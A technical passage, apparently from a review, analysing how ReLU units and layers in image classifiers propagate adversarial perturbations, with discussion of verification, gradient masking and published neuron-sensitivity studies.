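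A unit's bias is trained only on positions where the unit is active, because the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero. If the threshold rises so far that no training image activates the unit, its filter and bias receive no gradient from the loss, and the unit can stay off permanently.

A threshold of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use a more informative quantity, the smallest perturbation that brings a unit to its switching point. For a first-layer unit under an L∞ limit this is

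|z| / ‖w‖₁

which is the ε at which the worst-case change, ε‖w‖₁, equals |z|. For the edge filter ‖w‖₁ is 1, so the four positions in the table are 76.5, 2.6, 5.1 and 10.2 grey levels from switching. Doubling the weights and the bias doubles both z and ‖w‖₁ and leaves these distances unchanged. For an L2 limit the divisor is ‖w‖₂.

### Units that can switch and units that cannot

With a limit of eight grey levels, the edge unit's state is fixed at the positions with pre-activations of 0.30 and −0.04 but can switch at the other two. With a limit of two grey levels, it is fixed at all four.

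This distinction is central to robustness verification, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a given limit changes a classifier's answer. The verification literature calls a unit at a position a "neuron" or a "ReLU", and calls it stable if its state is fixed and unstable if it can switch. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, define stability relative to one image and its allowed perturbations, so a ReLU can be stable for one image and unstable for another. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, require the state to stay the same over the entire range of inputs, which is a much stronger condition.

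A unit with a fixed state can still be sensitive, since a unit that is always active passes on every change in full. But the response of a fixed-state unit is easy to calculate, because ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the unit is always active and by 0 if it is always inactive. If every unit in a network without max pooling had a fixed state, all the allowed perturbations would stay within one linear region, and finding the worst of them would be as simple as it is for one filter.

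If U units can switch between on and off, there are up to 2ᵁ combinations of their states, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes. In the worst case, a verifier's work grows at that rate.

To find out which units can switch, a verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each pre-activation. Under the usual rule, given in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a unit is always active if its lower bound is above zero and always inactive if its upper bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, its state is unknown.

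Interval arithmetic gets the bounds with the least computation. For the upper bound, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the largest value its input can take and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds the products and the bias. For the lower bound, it swaps the largest and smallest values. This gives the exact range in the first layer. In later layers the range is too wide, because the method treats the inputs as if they could all reach their extremes at once.

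In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a number x between 0 and 1 feeds two ReLU units, one computing x + 2 and the other −x + 2, and a third unit adds their outputs. The sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic bounds the first output between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, which gives a sum between 3 and 5.

In one MNIST network, with ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic and a slower, tighter method both gave an average of 61 switchable units in the first layer. In the second layer, interval arithmetic gave 188 and the tighter method 185. In the third, which has 100 units, they gave 70 and 32. In a deep network, then, many units may look switchable only because their bounds are loose.

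#### What a verifier does with a switchable unit

A verifier can replace the ReLU curve with straight lines that enclose it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard version. The upper line joins the outputs at the two ends of the pre-activation's range, and the lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope between 0 and 1.

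For the edge unit at 0.01, the pre-activation ranges from −0.021 to 0.041, and the upper line is about 0.014 high at a pre-activation of zero. The verifier must therefore allow for an output of 0.014 there, which the real unit never produces. Such errors add up over many units until the verifier can no longer prove that the network is robust, even when it is.

A verifier can eliminate the unit's error by splitting the problem in two, assuming the unit is active in one half and inactive in the other. The unit is then exactly linear in each half. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes verifiers that repeat such splits until they have settled every subproblem.

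Xiao and colleagues tested how much the number of switchable units matters. They started with an adversarially trained MNIST network and added measures one at a time, training a new network each time. The last measure was a penalty of −tanh(1 + ul) for each ReLU, where l and u are the bounds on its pre-activation. The product ul is positive when both bounds have the same sign and negative when they lie on either side of zero, so the penalty pushes units towards fixed states.

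| Training, ε = 0.1 | Switchable units per image | Average solving time | Images proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19% |
| Plus an L1 penalty on the weights | 505 | 22 s | 82% |
| Plus removal of very small weights | 503 | 12 s | 89% |
| Plus removal of ReLUs that rarely change state | 278 | 6.4 s | 92% |
| Plus the penalty on switchable units | 101 | 0.5 s | 94% |

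The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of an hour per image instead of two minutes. Having fewer switchable units explains only part of the speed-up. Sparse weights also simplify the verifier's equations, so removing very small weights halved the verification time while leaving the number of switchable units almost the same. Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of switching by varying only the penalty. A strong penalty cut the number of switchable units to 16% and made verification 65 times as fast, but lowered accuracy on clean images by one percentage point.

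Typical solve times are also far below the worst case. A network with 101 switchable units has up to 2¹⁰¹ combinations, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, but the solver took half a second, so it must have ruled out nearly all of them without examining them individually.

A network can become easier to verify without becoming more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the penalty cut the average number of switchable units from 666 to 54. The share of images proven robust rose from 7% to 20%, mainly because the verifier finished in time on more images. But accuracy fell from 31% to 27% under a PGD attack and from 51% to 40% on clean images.

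Croce and colleagues address the same problem using the distance from an input to the nearest switching point of any unit in the network. Within that distance, the network is exactly linear. The distance is too small for a useful guarantee in ordinary networks, so they added a training penalty that pushes switching points away from the training images. They report that adversarial training alone often left networks with no useful guarantee, which agrees with the 19% in the table.

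### Smooth activation functions

Plate and colleagues cite a survey that counted more than 400 proposed activation functions. Many are smooth, without ReLU's corner at zero, and the four cases do not apply to them. GELU, a common smooth alternative, has a slope of about 0.47 at −0.04, so a unit at that pre-activation passes on nearly half of a small change, while a ReLU unit there passes on none of it.

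A smooth activation function multiplies a change in its input by at most its steepest slope. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, has a slope below 1 everywhere, so it never enlarges a change. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so it can enlarge a change by up to 13%.

*Clip-and-Verify* extends the idea of a fixed state to other activation functions by calling a unit stable when the lines the verifier uses to bound the function match it exactly over the unit's range. A curved function can't meet this condition unless the range is negligibly narrow, so nearly every unit with a smooth activation counts as unstable, even where the curve is almost straight and the lines' error is small.

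### Filters that adversarial training turns into thresholds

Adversarial training can make a first layer depend heavily on its thresholds. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits against PGD perturbations with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. The network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A second network, trained the same way from different random weights, showed the same pattern, but an ordinarily trained network did not.

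A filter with one non-zero weight looks at a single pixel, so the unit computes

a = ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel's brightness, α is the weight and −β is the bias. The unit copies the image, rescales it and sets everything below a certain brightness to zero.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the activation stays at zero. It also stays at zero for every other pixel below 0.2. Pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can end up on either side of the threshold. Pixels above 0.8 always keep the unit on, so the activation changes by the full perturbation. For example, darkening a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 lowers the activation from 0.5 to 0.2.

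A pixel is immune if its brightness is below β/α − ε. Mądry and colleagues give this threshold as β − ε, which is exact only for α = 1. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the unit switches on at a brightness of 0.25, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 can switch it on even when the pixel is black.

Such filters suit MNIST unusually well. Most of each image is black background and most of the rest is nearly white, so few pixels are close to a threshold in the middle of the range. In a photograph, many more pixels have intermediate values.

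Xiao and colleagues offer a reason for the single weights. The worst-case change under an L∞ limit of ε is ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training encourages a small sum of absolute weights, and penalizing that sum is a standard way to drive many weights to zero. The argument is exact only for linear networks, but they saw a similar tendency towards sparse weights in the nonlinear networks they trained.

Thresholding does not by itself produce robustness. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Their adversarially trained network still classified 89% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they ran on it. The features they had found also included sparse second-layer filters and unusual output-layer biases, so the failure isn't specific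 to thresholds. It suggests that robustness depends on how the weights of all the layers work in combination. This would make sense because a thresholding filter still passes on changes to bright strokes, which later layers have to handle.

### The same comparison on colour photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) looked for similar filters in larger networks. They collected 71 publicly available models, spanning 13 architectures, trained to resist L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They then compared the three-by-three filters in these models with those in an ordinarily trained model of each architecture.

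In the first layer, almost all the robust models had many filters that compute a weighted sum of one pixel's red, green and blue values. The ordinary models had the usual variety of edge and colour filters. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the two groups using a divergence that is zero when two sets of filters have the same distribution of shapes. Their chart by depth shows a much higher divergence in the first layer than in the other early layers, but this peak disappears when they combine the first and second layers' filters. They give no number for the first layer alone. Across all layers, the divergence was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The comparison excludes the ImageNet models' first layers because their filters are larger than three by three.

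Gavrikov and Keuper hypothesize that these filters act as thresholds. In support, they plotted the first-layer activations of one robust CIFAR-10 network for an image and its perturbed version. Some filters showed no difference between the two over large regions, such as the cat or the background. This is limited evidence for thresholding, because any ReLU unit shows no difference where it is off for both images, and the plot doesn't include an ordinary network for comparison. A unit that is off also passes on no image content from that region, so later layers have to get that content from other units, which may pass on the perturbation as well.

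The perturbations are also much smaller than on MNIST. With ε = 8/255 and weights whose absolute values add up to 1, the unit can switch only at pixels whose weighted colour is within eight grey levels of the threshold. That is far fewer pixels than on MNIST, but the perturbation still passes in full wherever the unit is on.

### Whether thresholds hide gradients from an attack

A thresholding unit that is off has a zero gradient, so an attack that relies on gradients may fail to find a damaging perturbation even when one exists. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a network look more robust than it is.

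At a black pixel, ReLU(x − 0.5) has zero output and zero gradient. Under an L∞ limit of 0.3, no perturbation can activate the unit, so its output stays at zero, as the gradient suggests. Under an L1 limit of 10, an attacker can turn ten black pixels completely white, which raises the activation at each from 0 to 0.5, even though the gradient at all ten is zero in the original image.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested for the problem on MNIST. They trained the same kind of network as Mądry and colleagues against L∞, L2 or L1 perturbations and attacked each version in several ways. Two of the attacks use only the network's predictions, not its gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack also starts from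 a misclassified image, but resets individual pixels to their original values whenever the image stays misclassified. The table shows the remaining accuracy on the first 1,000 test images.

| Attack | Trained against L∞ | Trained against L2 | Trained against L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit of 2 | 68.8% | 69.2% | 38.7% |
| Boundary Attack, L2 limit of 2 | 18.2% | 81.4% | 62.1% |
| PGD, L1 limit of 10 | 61.8% | 51.1% | 74.6% |
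| Pointwise Attack, L1 limit of 10 | 5.3% | 83.3% | 89.1% |

PGD was the stronger of the two attacks on the networks trained against L2 and L1, as expected of a method with more information. On the L∞-trained network, PGD was much weaker than the other attack, which is a typical sign of masked gradients. That network was also the only one of the three with many single-weight filters.

This difference plausibly comes from the norm used to limit the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the worst-case change in a weighted sum is proportional to the filter's length ‖w‖₂, so for a given length it doesn't depend on how sparse the weights are. Under an L1 limit, the change is proportional to the largest single weight, so spreading the weights out reduces it. Of the three limits, only L∞ makes the change smallest when a filter of a given length has a single large weight.

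The masking appeared under L1 and L2 limits, which the network was not trained for, and all the L∞ attacks in the comparison used gradients, so these results do not show that the network's robustness to L∞ perturbations is an illusion. Exact verification is a better check because it doesn't depend on finding an attack. Xiao and colleagues used it to show that the true accuracy of one of their L∞-trained MNIST networks, at ε = 0.3, was between 80.7% and 81.7%. A 40-step PGD attack had left 92.1% of images correctly classified. Most of the apparent robustness was therefore real, but PGD had missed successful perturbations for about a tenth of the images. That network was trained with extra penalties, and the gap may not come from thresholding filters.

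The link between the filters and masking is only a correlation. Maini and colleagues also trained networks against L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations at once, choosing the most damaging of the three steps at each stage of the attack. Adjusting the L∞ step size reduced the number of thresholding filters in these networks and improved accuracy under gradient-free attacks. Their best network classified 58.4% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 3.7% for the L∞-trained network. But they found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters and the amount of masking, and a network with more of these filters sometimes resisted gradient-free attacks better than one with fewer.

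## Measured sensitivity before and after activation

ReLU never enlarges a change at any position, but it can enlarge the relative change, which is the size of the change divided by the size of the unperturbed feature map. Zhang and colleagues measured relative change before and after ReLU in trained networks. In every layer they tabulated, it was at least three times as large after ReLU, and they concluded that ReLU amplifies adversarial error. The measurements are useful, but they don't support that conclusion, because ReLU also removes much of the unperturbed feature map, so the relative change can rise while the change itself shrinks.

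### Neuron sensitivity and the sensitivity ratio

The study dates from 2019. Most of the results below come from its 2020 revision, and Zhang and colleagues published it in a journal in 2021. They start with pairs of images, each consisting of a clean image x and an attacked version x′. A unit's neuron sensitivity is the average absolute difference between its feature maps for the two. With F(x) for the map and N for the number of pairs,

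neuron sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁

The formula sums over positions. Dividing the sum by the number of positions gives the average and doesn't change the ranking of units within a layer. The "sensitive neurons" are the 10% of units with the highest values in each layer.

*Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (2019) calls almost the same quantity "vulnerability". Software functions named "neuron sensitivity" may compute something else. The one in MindSpore (2023), Huawei's machine-learning library, averages each feature map before subtracting, so opposite changes at different positions cancel.

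Neuron sensitivity is hard to compare between layers, because a layer with large values will usually show large differences. The sensitivity ratio therefore divides each image's change by the size of the original map, and then averages over images:

sensitivity ratio = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖F(xᵢ)‖₁

A ratio of 1 means that the total change is as large as the original total. If the attacked map were unrelated to the original, and the values in both followed the same bell curve centred on zero, the ratio would be about 1.4.

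Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-16 and Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. They attacked these networks with FGSM, with PGD under L∞ and L2 limits, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. They also added Gaussian noise at five strengths. They trained an adversarial counterpart to each ordinary network on equal numbers of clean and PGD images, with ε = 8 (in grey levels, as in all their figures below).

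The ordinary VGG-16 correctly classified 91.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 20.6% under PGD with ε = 2, and 0.1% with ε = 8. The adversarially trained VGG-16 scored 85.1%, 72.2% and 37.2%. The measurements on the ordinary network at ε = 8 were therefore taken while it misclassified almost every image.

### The ratios on either side of ReLU

The most detailed measurements cover the last four convolutional layers of VGG-16 under L∞ PGD. In the table, "conv10" is the output of the tenth convolution and "ReLU10" is the output of the ReLU that follows it.

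| Where measured | Ordinary, ε = 1 | Ordinary, ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| ReLU10 | 2.14 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 2.52 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| ReLU11 | 4.26 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 3.22 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| ReLU12 | 5.43 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 4.05 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
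| ReLU13 | 7.36 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 8.24 |

In the ordinary network at ε = 8, the ratio goes from 1.18 to 9.96 at the first ReLU in the table and drops to 1.42 at the next convolution. The adversarially trained network has lower values everywhere but follows the same pattern, rising from 0.42 to 2.52 and then falling to 0.62.

The apparent benefit of adversarial training also depends on whether the ratio is measured before or after the ReLU. At ε = 8, the ordinary network's ratio is 2.8 times the adversarially trained network's at both conv10 and conv13. After the ReLUs, it is 4.0 times as large for conv10 and 1.9 times as large for conv13.

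### The shrinking denominator

Take a feature map with four positions, and suppose that a perturbation raises the pre-activation at each by 0.1.

| | Original values | Perturbed values | Total change | Original total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | −0.5, −0.4, 0.05, −0.3 | −0.4, −0.3, 0.15, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| After ReLU | 0, 0, 0.05, 0 | 0, 0, 0.15, 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |

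ReLU blocks three quarters of the change but also removes 96% of the original total, so the ratio of the change to the original total rises from 0.32 to 2. The total falls this much because negative values count towards it before ReLU but not afterwards.

For a single map, the ratio after ReLU equals the ratio before it, multiplied by the share of the change that survives and divided by the share of the original total that survives. In the example, this is 0.32 × 0.25/0.04 = 2. As proved earlier, the share of the change that survives can't exceed 1, so ReLU alone can raise the ratio only by shrinking the denominator. The average ratio rises 8.4-fold between conv10 and ReLU10 at ε = 8. For a single map's ratio to rise that much, ReLU must remove at least 88% of the map's original total.

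The rise in measured sensitivity after activation depends on how sparsely the unit is active. Suppose the pre-activations follow a normal distribution and a perturbation shifts all of them by the same small amount. If the unit is active at half of all positions, ReLU halves both the total change and the original total, so the change as a proportion of the total stays the same. If the unit is active at 16% of positions, this proportion rises 2.2-fold, and at 2.3% it rises 5.4-fold. The two sparser units pass on less of the change than the unit active at half of all positions, even though their ratios make them look more sensitive.

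Either very sparse units or the order of the calculation might explain the published jumps. Zhang and colleagues divide before averaging, so a few nearly empty maps can dominate the result. The layout of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 makes such maps likely. A version of the network on the code-hosting site GitLink has pooling layers after the second, fourth, seventh and tenth convolutions, so each map in the last three convolutional layers has only two by two positions. If Zhang and colleagues used the same layout, most of the table comes from maps with four values, like the one in the example.

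If only one of the four positions is active and the perturbation raises it by 0.1, the ratio of the change to the original activation is 1 when that activation was 0.1, 10 when it was 0.01, and 100 when it was 0.001. If small activations are spread about evenly, each tenfold step toward zero covers a tenth as many images but gives ratios ten times as large, so every step adds the same amount to the average. The average then has no stable value, because it depends on how close to zero the least active map in the sample is. Pre-activations rarely cause this problem, since all four values would have to be close to zero at once.

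The full rows of the published table are largely consistent with this. As ε goes from 1 to 8, the ordinary network's ratio at conv12 rises at every step, from 0.83 to 1.54. At ReLU12 the ratio jumps from 5.43 at ε = 1 to 20.60 at ε = 2, then fluctuates without rising further and is 20.59 at ε = 8. It is hard to believe that the change itself, as opposed to the ratio, doesn't grow when the attack becomes four times as strong.

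The denominator also explains why the ratio falls again at the next convolution. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and changes by 1, and another has an activation of 0.01 and changes by 0.2. Their ratios are 0.1 and 20, which average about 10. A unit in the next layer that adds the two goes from 10.01 to 11.21, a ratio of 0.12. The second unit accounts for nearly all of the average ratio but only a sixth of the change that reaches the next layer.

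GitLink's layout has a pooling layer between ReLU10 and conv11, so pooling could account for some of the first drop. But the ratio also falls from 9.12 at ReLU11 to 1.54 at conv12, with only the convolution between them.

A better test of amplification would compare the total change before ReLU with the total change after it, without normalizing either. Neuron sensitivity is already an unnormalized measure. If a relative measure is needed, dividing the total change over all images by the total original activation would keep nearly empty maps from dominating.

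### Normalization and empty maps

The argument so far assumes that ReLU is the only step between the two measured points. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their VGG-16 has batch normalization between each convolution and its ReLU. The name "VGG-16" could mean either, since PyTorch offers versions with and without normalization. Code on DagsHub for VGG networks with a single linear layer at the end, as in the study, normalizes between the convolution and the ReLU. This makes normalization plausible, though the study did not use that code.

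Normalization would affect the measured sensitivity because it moves the zero point. Let the filter's raw responses in the example be 1.5, 1.6, 2.05 and 1.7, with a mean response of 2 over the training images and a standard deviation of 1. A rise of 0.1 at each position changes the total of 6.85 by 0.4, a ratio of 0.058. Subtracting the mean gives the pre-activations from the table and a ratio of 0.32. ReLU then raises the ratio to 2. Someone who measured only the filter's output and the ReLU's output would see a 34-fold rise and might credit all of it to ReLU, although normalization produced a 5.5-fold rise.

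Normalization could also enlarge the absolute change if it divides by a small standard deviation. A network with normalization could therefore have a real increase in error between "conv" and "ReLU", but ReLU wouldn't be the cause.

The paper also gives no rule for maps that are all zero after ReLU, where the ratio is undefined because the original total is zero. Such maps may be common. If a unit is active at 16% of positions, and its four positions switch on and off independently, its map is all zero for about half of all images. In practice, neighbouring positions tend to be active together, which makes all-zero maps even more common.

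The published averages are finite, so the calculation must have used some rule for empty maps. Leaving them out would exclude every case in which the perturbation activates a unit that was off throughout the image, and an attack might depend on such changes. Adding a small constant to the denominator would keep those cases but make the average depend on the constant. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, an empty map that changed by 0.1 would have a ratio of ten million, which is hard to reconcile with averages below 21.

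### The ratio across layers

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the ratio for each convolutional layer of VGG-16, averaged over the layer's sensitive units. Under PGD, the ratio rose from layer to layer, and it rose faster in the ordinary network than in the adversarially trained one. Under Gaussian noise, the ordinary network's ratio peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose through the remaining layers. They suggest that early units respond strongly to noise because it contains a lot of fine detail. That could be right, but an unusually small denominator at the third layer would produce the same peak.

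They present the chart as a study of error amplification, an idea from earlier work. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes small perturbations as growing progressively through a network. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) makes a similar claim and illustrates it with feature maps that activate in regions with no relevant content.

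But whether a perturbation grows can depend on the distance measure. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) compared clean and attacked features by normalized Euclidean distance and by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors. In convolutional layers the perturbation grew by cosine distance but not by Euclidean distance, and in fully connected layers the reverse was true.

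### Sensitive units and the wrong answer

A unit that changes a lot may contribute little to the classifier's mistake. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used PGD to push images towards a chosen wrong class. For each unit just before the final linear layer, they calculated its direct contribution to the wrong answer by multiplying its activation on the attacked image by its weight for that class. They then compared the units' rankings by contribution and by sensitivity.

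On CIFAR-10 the rank correlation averaged 0.428 over the ten target classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. On ImageNet it was above 0.35 for more than 85% of classes and above 0.40 for more than half. These correlations are moderate; at 0.428, one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other.

Some of that association is nearly automatic. If a unit is off for the clean image and on for the attacked one, its change equals its new activation, which is also a factor in its contribution. The attack also raises the score of the chosen class, so it favours units with large weights for that class. The correlation therefore can't show that a unit's sensitivity causes the error. Comparing it with the correlation for random perturbations of the same size would show how much of it comes from the overlap between the two quantities.

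Zhang and colleagues also compare the two lists of top units by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. For CIFAR-10, they report an average similarity of 0.554 and a minimum of 0.46. But the formula as printed can't give a value below 0.5 for two lists of equal length, even if they share no units. The published numbers probably come from a variant, perhaps one that counts each substitution as two edits, so the rank correlation is safer to rely on.

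Which units are sensitive also depends on the target class, but mainly near the output. In the 2019 version's lists, the same six first-layer units ranked highest for different targets, in nearly the same order. The lists of about fifty units were still nearly identical at the eleventh convolution but largely different at the thirteenth. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that attacks exploit the same flaws in early layers but different units in late ones.

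In the first layer, the size of the weights may be a simpler explanation. A unit's change there is w·δ, so a unit with large weights changes a lot under almost any perturbation, whatever the perturbation targets. Dividing each unit's change by the norm of its weights would show whether anything besides weight size contributes.

#### Scaling down the sensitive units

Correlations do not establish whether the classifier depends on the sensitive units, so Zhang and colleagues tested this in the ordinary VGG-16 by multiplying the activations of the most sensitive 10% of units by a factor β below 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units chosen at random from the rest, and averaged the results over three random choices.

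Clean accuracy fell quickly as β decreased for the sensitive units and collapsed at about β = 0.7, where the control network still worked. At β = 0.95, the two networks had similar clean accuracy, but scaling down the sensitive units gave better accuracy under attack. That advantage disappeared at smaller β because the network could no longer classify even clean images.

Unlike the rankings, this experiment is causal. It shows that the network's accuracy depends more on the sensitive units than on the control units, but not that their sensitivity is the reason. Units with large activations tend to change by large amounts, and multiplying by 0.95 also takes more away from them. An activation of 2 loses 0.1, while an activation of 0.1 loses only 0.005. A control group with the same average activation would separate the effect of sensitivity from the effect of activation size.

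#### Training the sensitive units to change less

The last experiment adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the sensitive units' outputs on clean and attacked images. In the 2019 version, Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to different ranges of layers in VGG-16 and found that applying it to the eighth to thirteenth convolutions gave the most robust network. In the 2020 version, the network trained with the penalty classified 39.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD, compared with 37.4% for the adversarially trained baseline.

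A gain of 2.2 percentage points is about three times the sampling error expected from 10,000 test images, but networks trained from different random starts also vary, and that variation could be of a similar size. Training with the penalty is also an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than a correlation would that such a penalty can help. However, it can change every weight in the network, so the greater robustness may not come from the lower sensitivity of the chosen units.

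### The smallest change to a unit that causes an error

All these measurements show how a unit responds to changes in the image. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) instead keep the image fixed and change one unit's output directly. They define the unit's sensitivity by Δ, the smallest change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. A smaller Δ means higher sensitivity, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' measure a larger value does.

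For a unit that feeds the final linear layer, Δ follows from the weights. Suppose the correct class y has a score of l(y) and another class k has l(k). If the unit's output changes by δ, each score changes by δ times the unit's weight for that class. Class k catches up when

δ = (l(y) − l(k)) / (w(k) − w(y))

If class y leads class k by 3 points, and a unit has a weight of 0.2 for y and 0.7 for k, its output has to rise by 3/0.5 = 6 to close the gap. A second unit with weights of 1.0 and −0.5 has to fall by only 2, so it counts as more sensitive. With more than two classes, Δ is the smallest change that closes the gap between y and any wrong class.

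This measure doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it doesn't account for whether a change in the image could produce the required δ. If the second unit takes its input from a ReLU whose output is 1, that value can fall by at most 1. Zhang and colleagues' measure records how far the unit moved but not whether the movement mattered. A unit is a plausible cause of an error if it moves by a substantial fraction of its Δ, in the direction that helps the wrong class.

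In measurements on whole layers, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks with good robustness to changes in the image were still highly vulnerable when an attacker perturbed their intermediate layers directly. *APEX* (2026) injected noise into one ReLU layer at a time in ten ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100, and noise in deeper layers spread the predictions over more classes. The noise level matters when comparing layers, because the same noise is a larger disturbance to a layer with small activations.

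In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) look at both how much an attack changes the units just before the final layer and how much those units affect the prediction. They argue that the difference in activation isn't enough to rank units, since a unit with a large activation may have a tiny weight. They therefore multiply activation by weight, and also consider replacing a unit's clean value with its attacked value to see how much the prediction changes.

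Li and colleagues rank units by comparing a class of clean images with a class of attacked images. They compute a range of typical values for each unit in each class and rank the units by the gap between the two ranges, which is zero if the ranges overlap. They found this more stable than ranking by the difference for a single image. However, a unit that changes sharply in one image can still have a gap of zero if its values vary widely across the class.

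#### Attacks aimed at one unit

Suri and Evans use Δ to build an attack. They compute the output the classifier would give if one chosen unit changed by its Δ, then adjust the image within the usual limit to bring the real output as close to that as possible. In the stronger versions, they try this separately for the 4, 8 or 16 units with the smallest Δ and count the attack as successful if any attempt works. The table gives the share of successful attacks on VGG-19 with CIFAR-10 and an L∞ limit of 8/255.

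| Training | PGD | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| With a penalty on sensitivity | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, attacking a single unit is nearly as effective as attacking the full model. This holds for the ordinary ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, where attacking one unit succeeded in 98.1% of cases and PGD on the full model succeeded in 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs many more units.

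For adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded less often as the target unit's Δ increased, up to about the 400th of 512 units. This suggests that Δ is related to real vulnerability. The pattern did not hold for the remaining units, because they barely vary across the dataset and no image is likely to move them by their Δ. Attacks aimed at these units still found errors, but a success doesn't show that the chosen unit was responsible, because the attack only has to match an output and a changed image moves all the units at once.

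Removing units gives more direct evidence. Suri and Evans removed 20% of the most sensitive units to try to make a network more robust, but accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they scaled down sensitive units, although the two groups defined sensitivity differently. In both studies, the units that an attacker can exploit are also ones that the classifier needs.

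They then tried to reduce sensitivity by adding a training penalty that discourages large differences between a unit's weights for different classes and keeps any one unit from supplying too much of a class's score. Rewarding large values of Δ directly doesn't work, because a network can achieve them just by inflating its scores or shrinking its weights. The network trained with the penalty was 92.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 93.0% for ordinary training and 78.3% for adversarial training.

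Judged by the strongest attack on each, the adversarially trained network was clearly more robust to L∞ attacks than the penalized one. Suri and Evans report that the penalized network was slightly more robust, based on PGD success rates of 49.5% against it and 50.7% against the adversarially trained network. But in their own table, the attack on 16 units fooled the penalized network on 66.9% of images, so PGD must have missed many perturbations that work.

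## How the change grows or shrinks from layer to layer

A change in the image passes through every earlier layer before it reaches a deep unit, and each layer can enlarge it, shrink it or turn it into a different pattern. The input-unit gradient g combines all these effects. Splitting g into one factor per layer shows where a change grows.

Let W₁ be a matrix with one row for each first-layer unit at each position, containing that unit's weights. A small change δ in the image changes the first layer's pre-activations by W₁δ. ReLU passes on the entries where a unit is on and blocks the rest, which is the same as multiplying by a matrix D₁ with 1s and 0s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The second layer does the same with W₂ and D₂. For a third-layer unit with filter w at one position,

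Δz = w · D₂W₂D₁W₁δ

The product D₁W₁ is the first layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A max-pooling layer contributes one more matrix of 0s and 1s, in which each row has a single 1 marking the largest value in its pooling window. Unlike the weights, the 0s and 1s depend on the image. Like the earlier first-order estimate, the formula is exact only within one linear region.

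Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum over paths from a pixel to the unit. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, write the derivative for one pixel as

∂z/∂xᵢ = Σ (product of the weights along a path) × (product of the slopes along it)

With ReLU and max pooling, the second factor is 1 if every ReLU on the path is active and every pooling window on the path selects the path's input. Otherwise the factor is 0, and the path is closed.

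### Changes that add and changes that cancel

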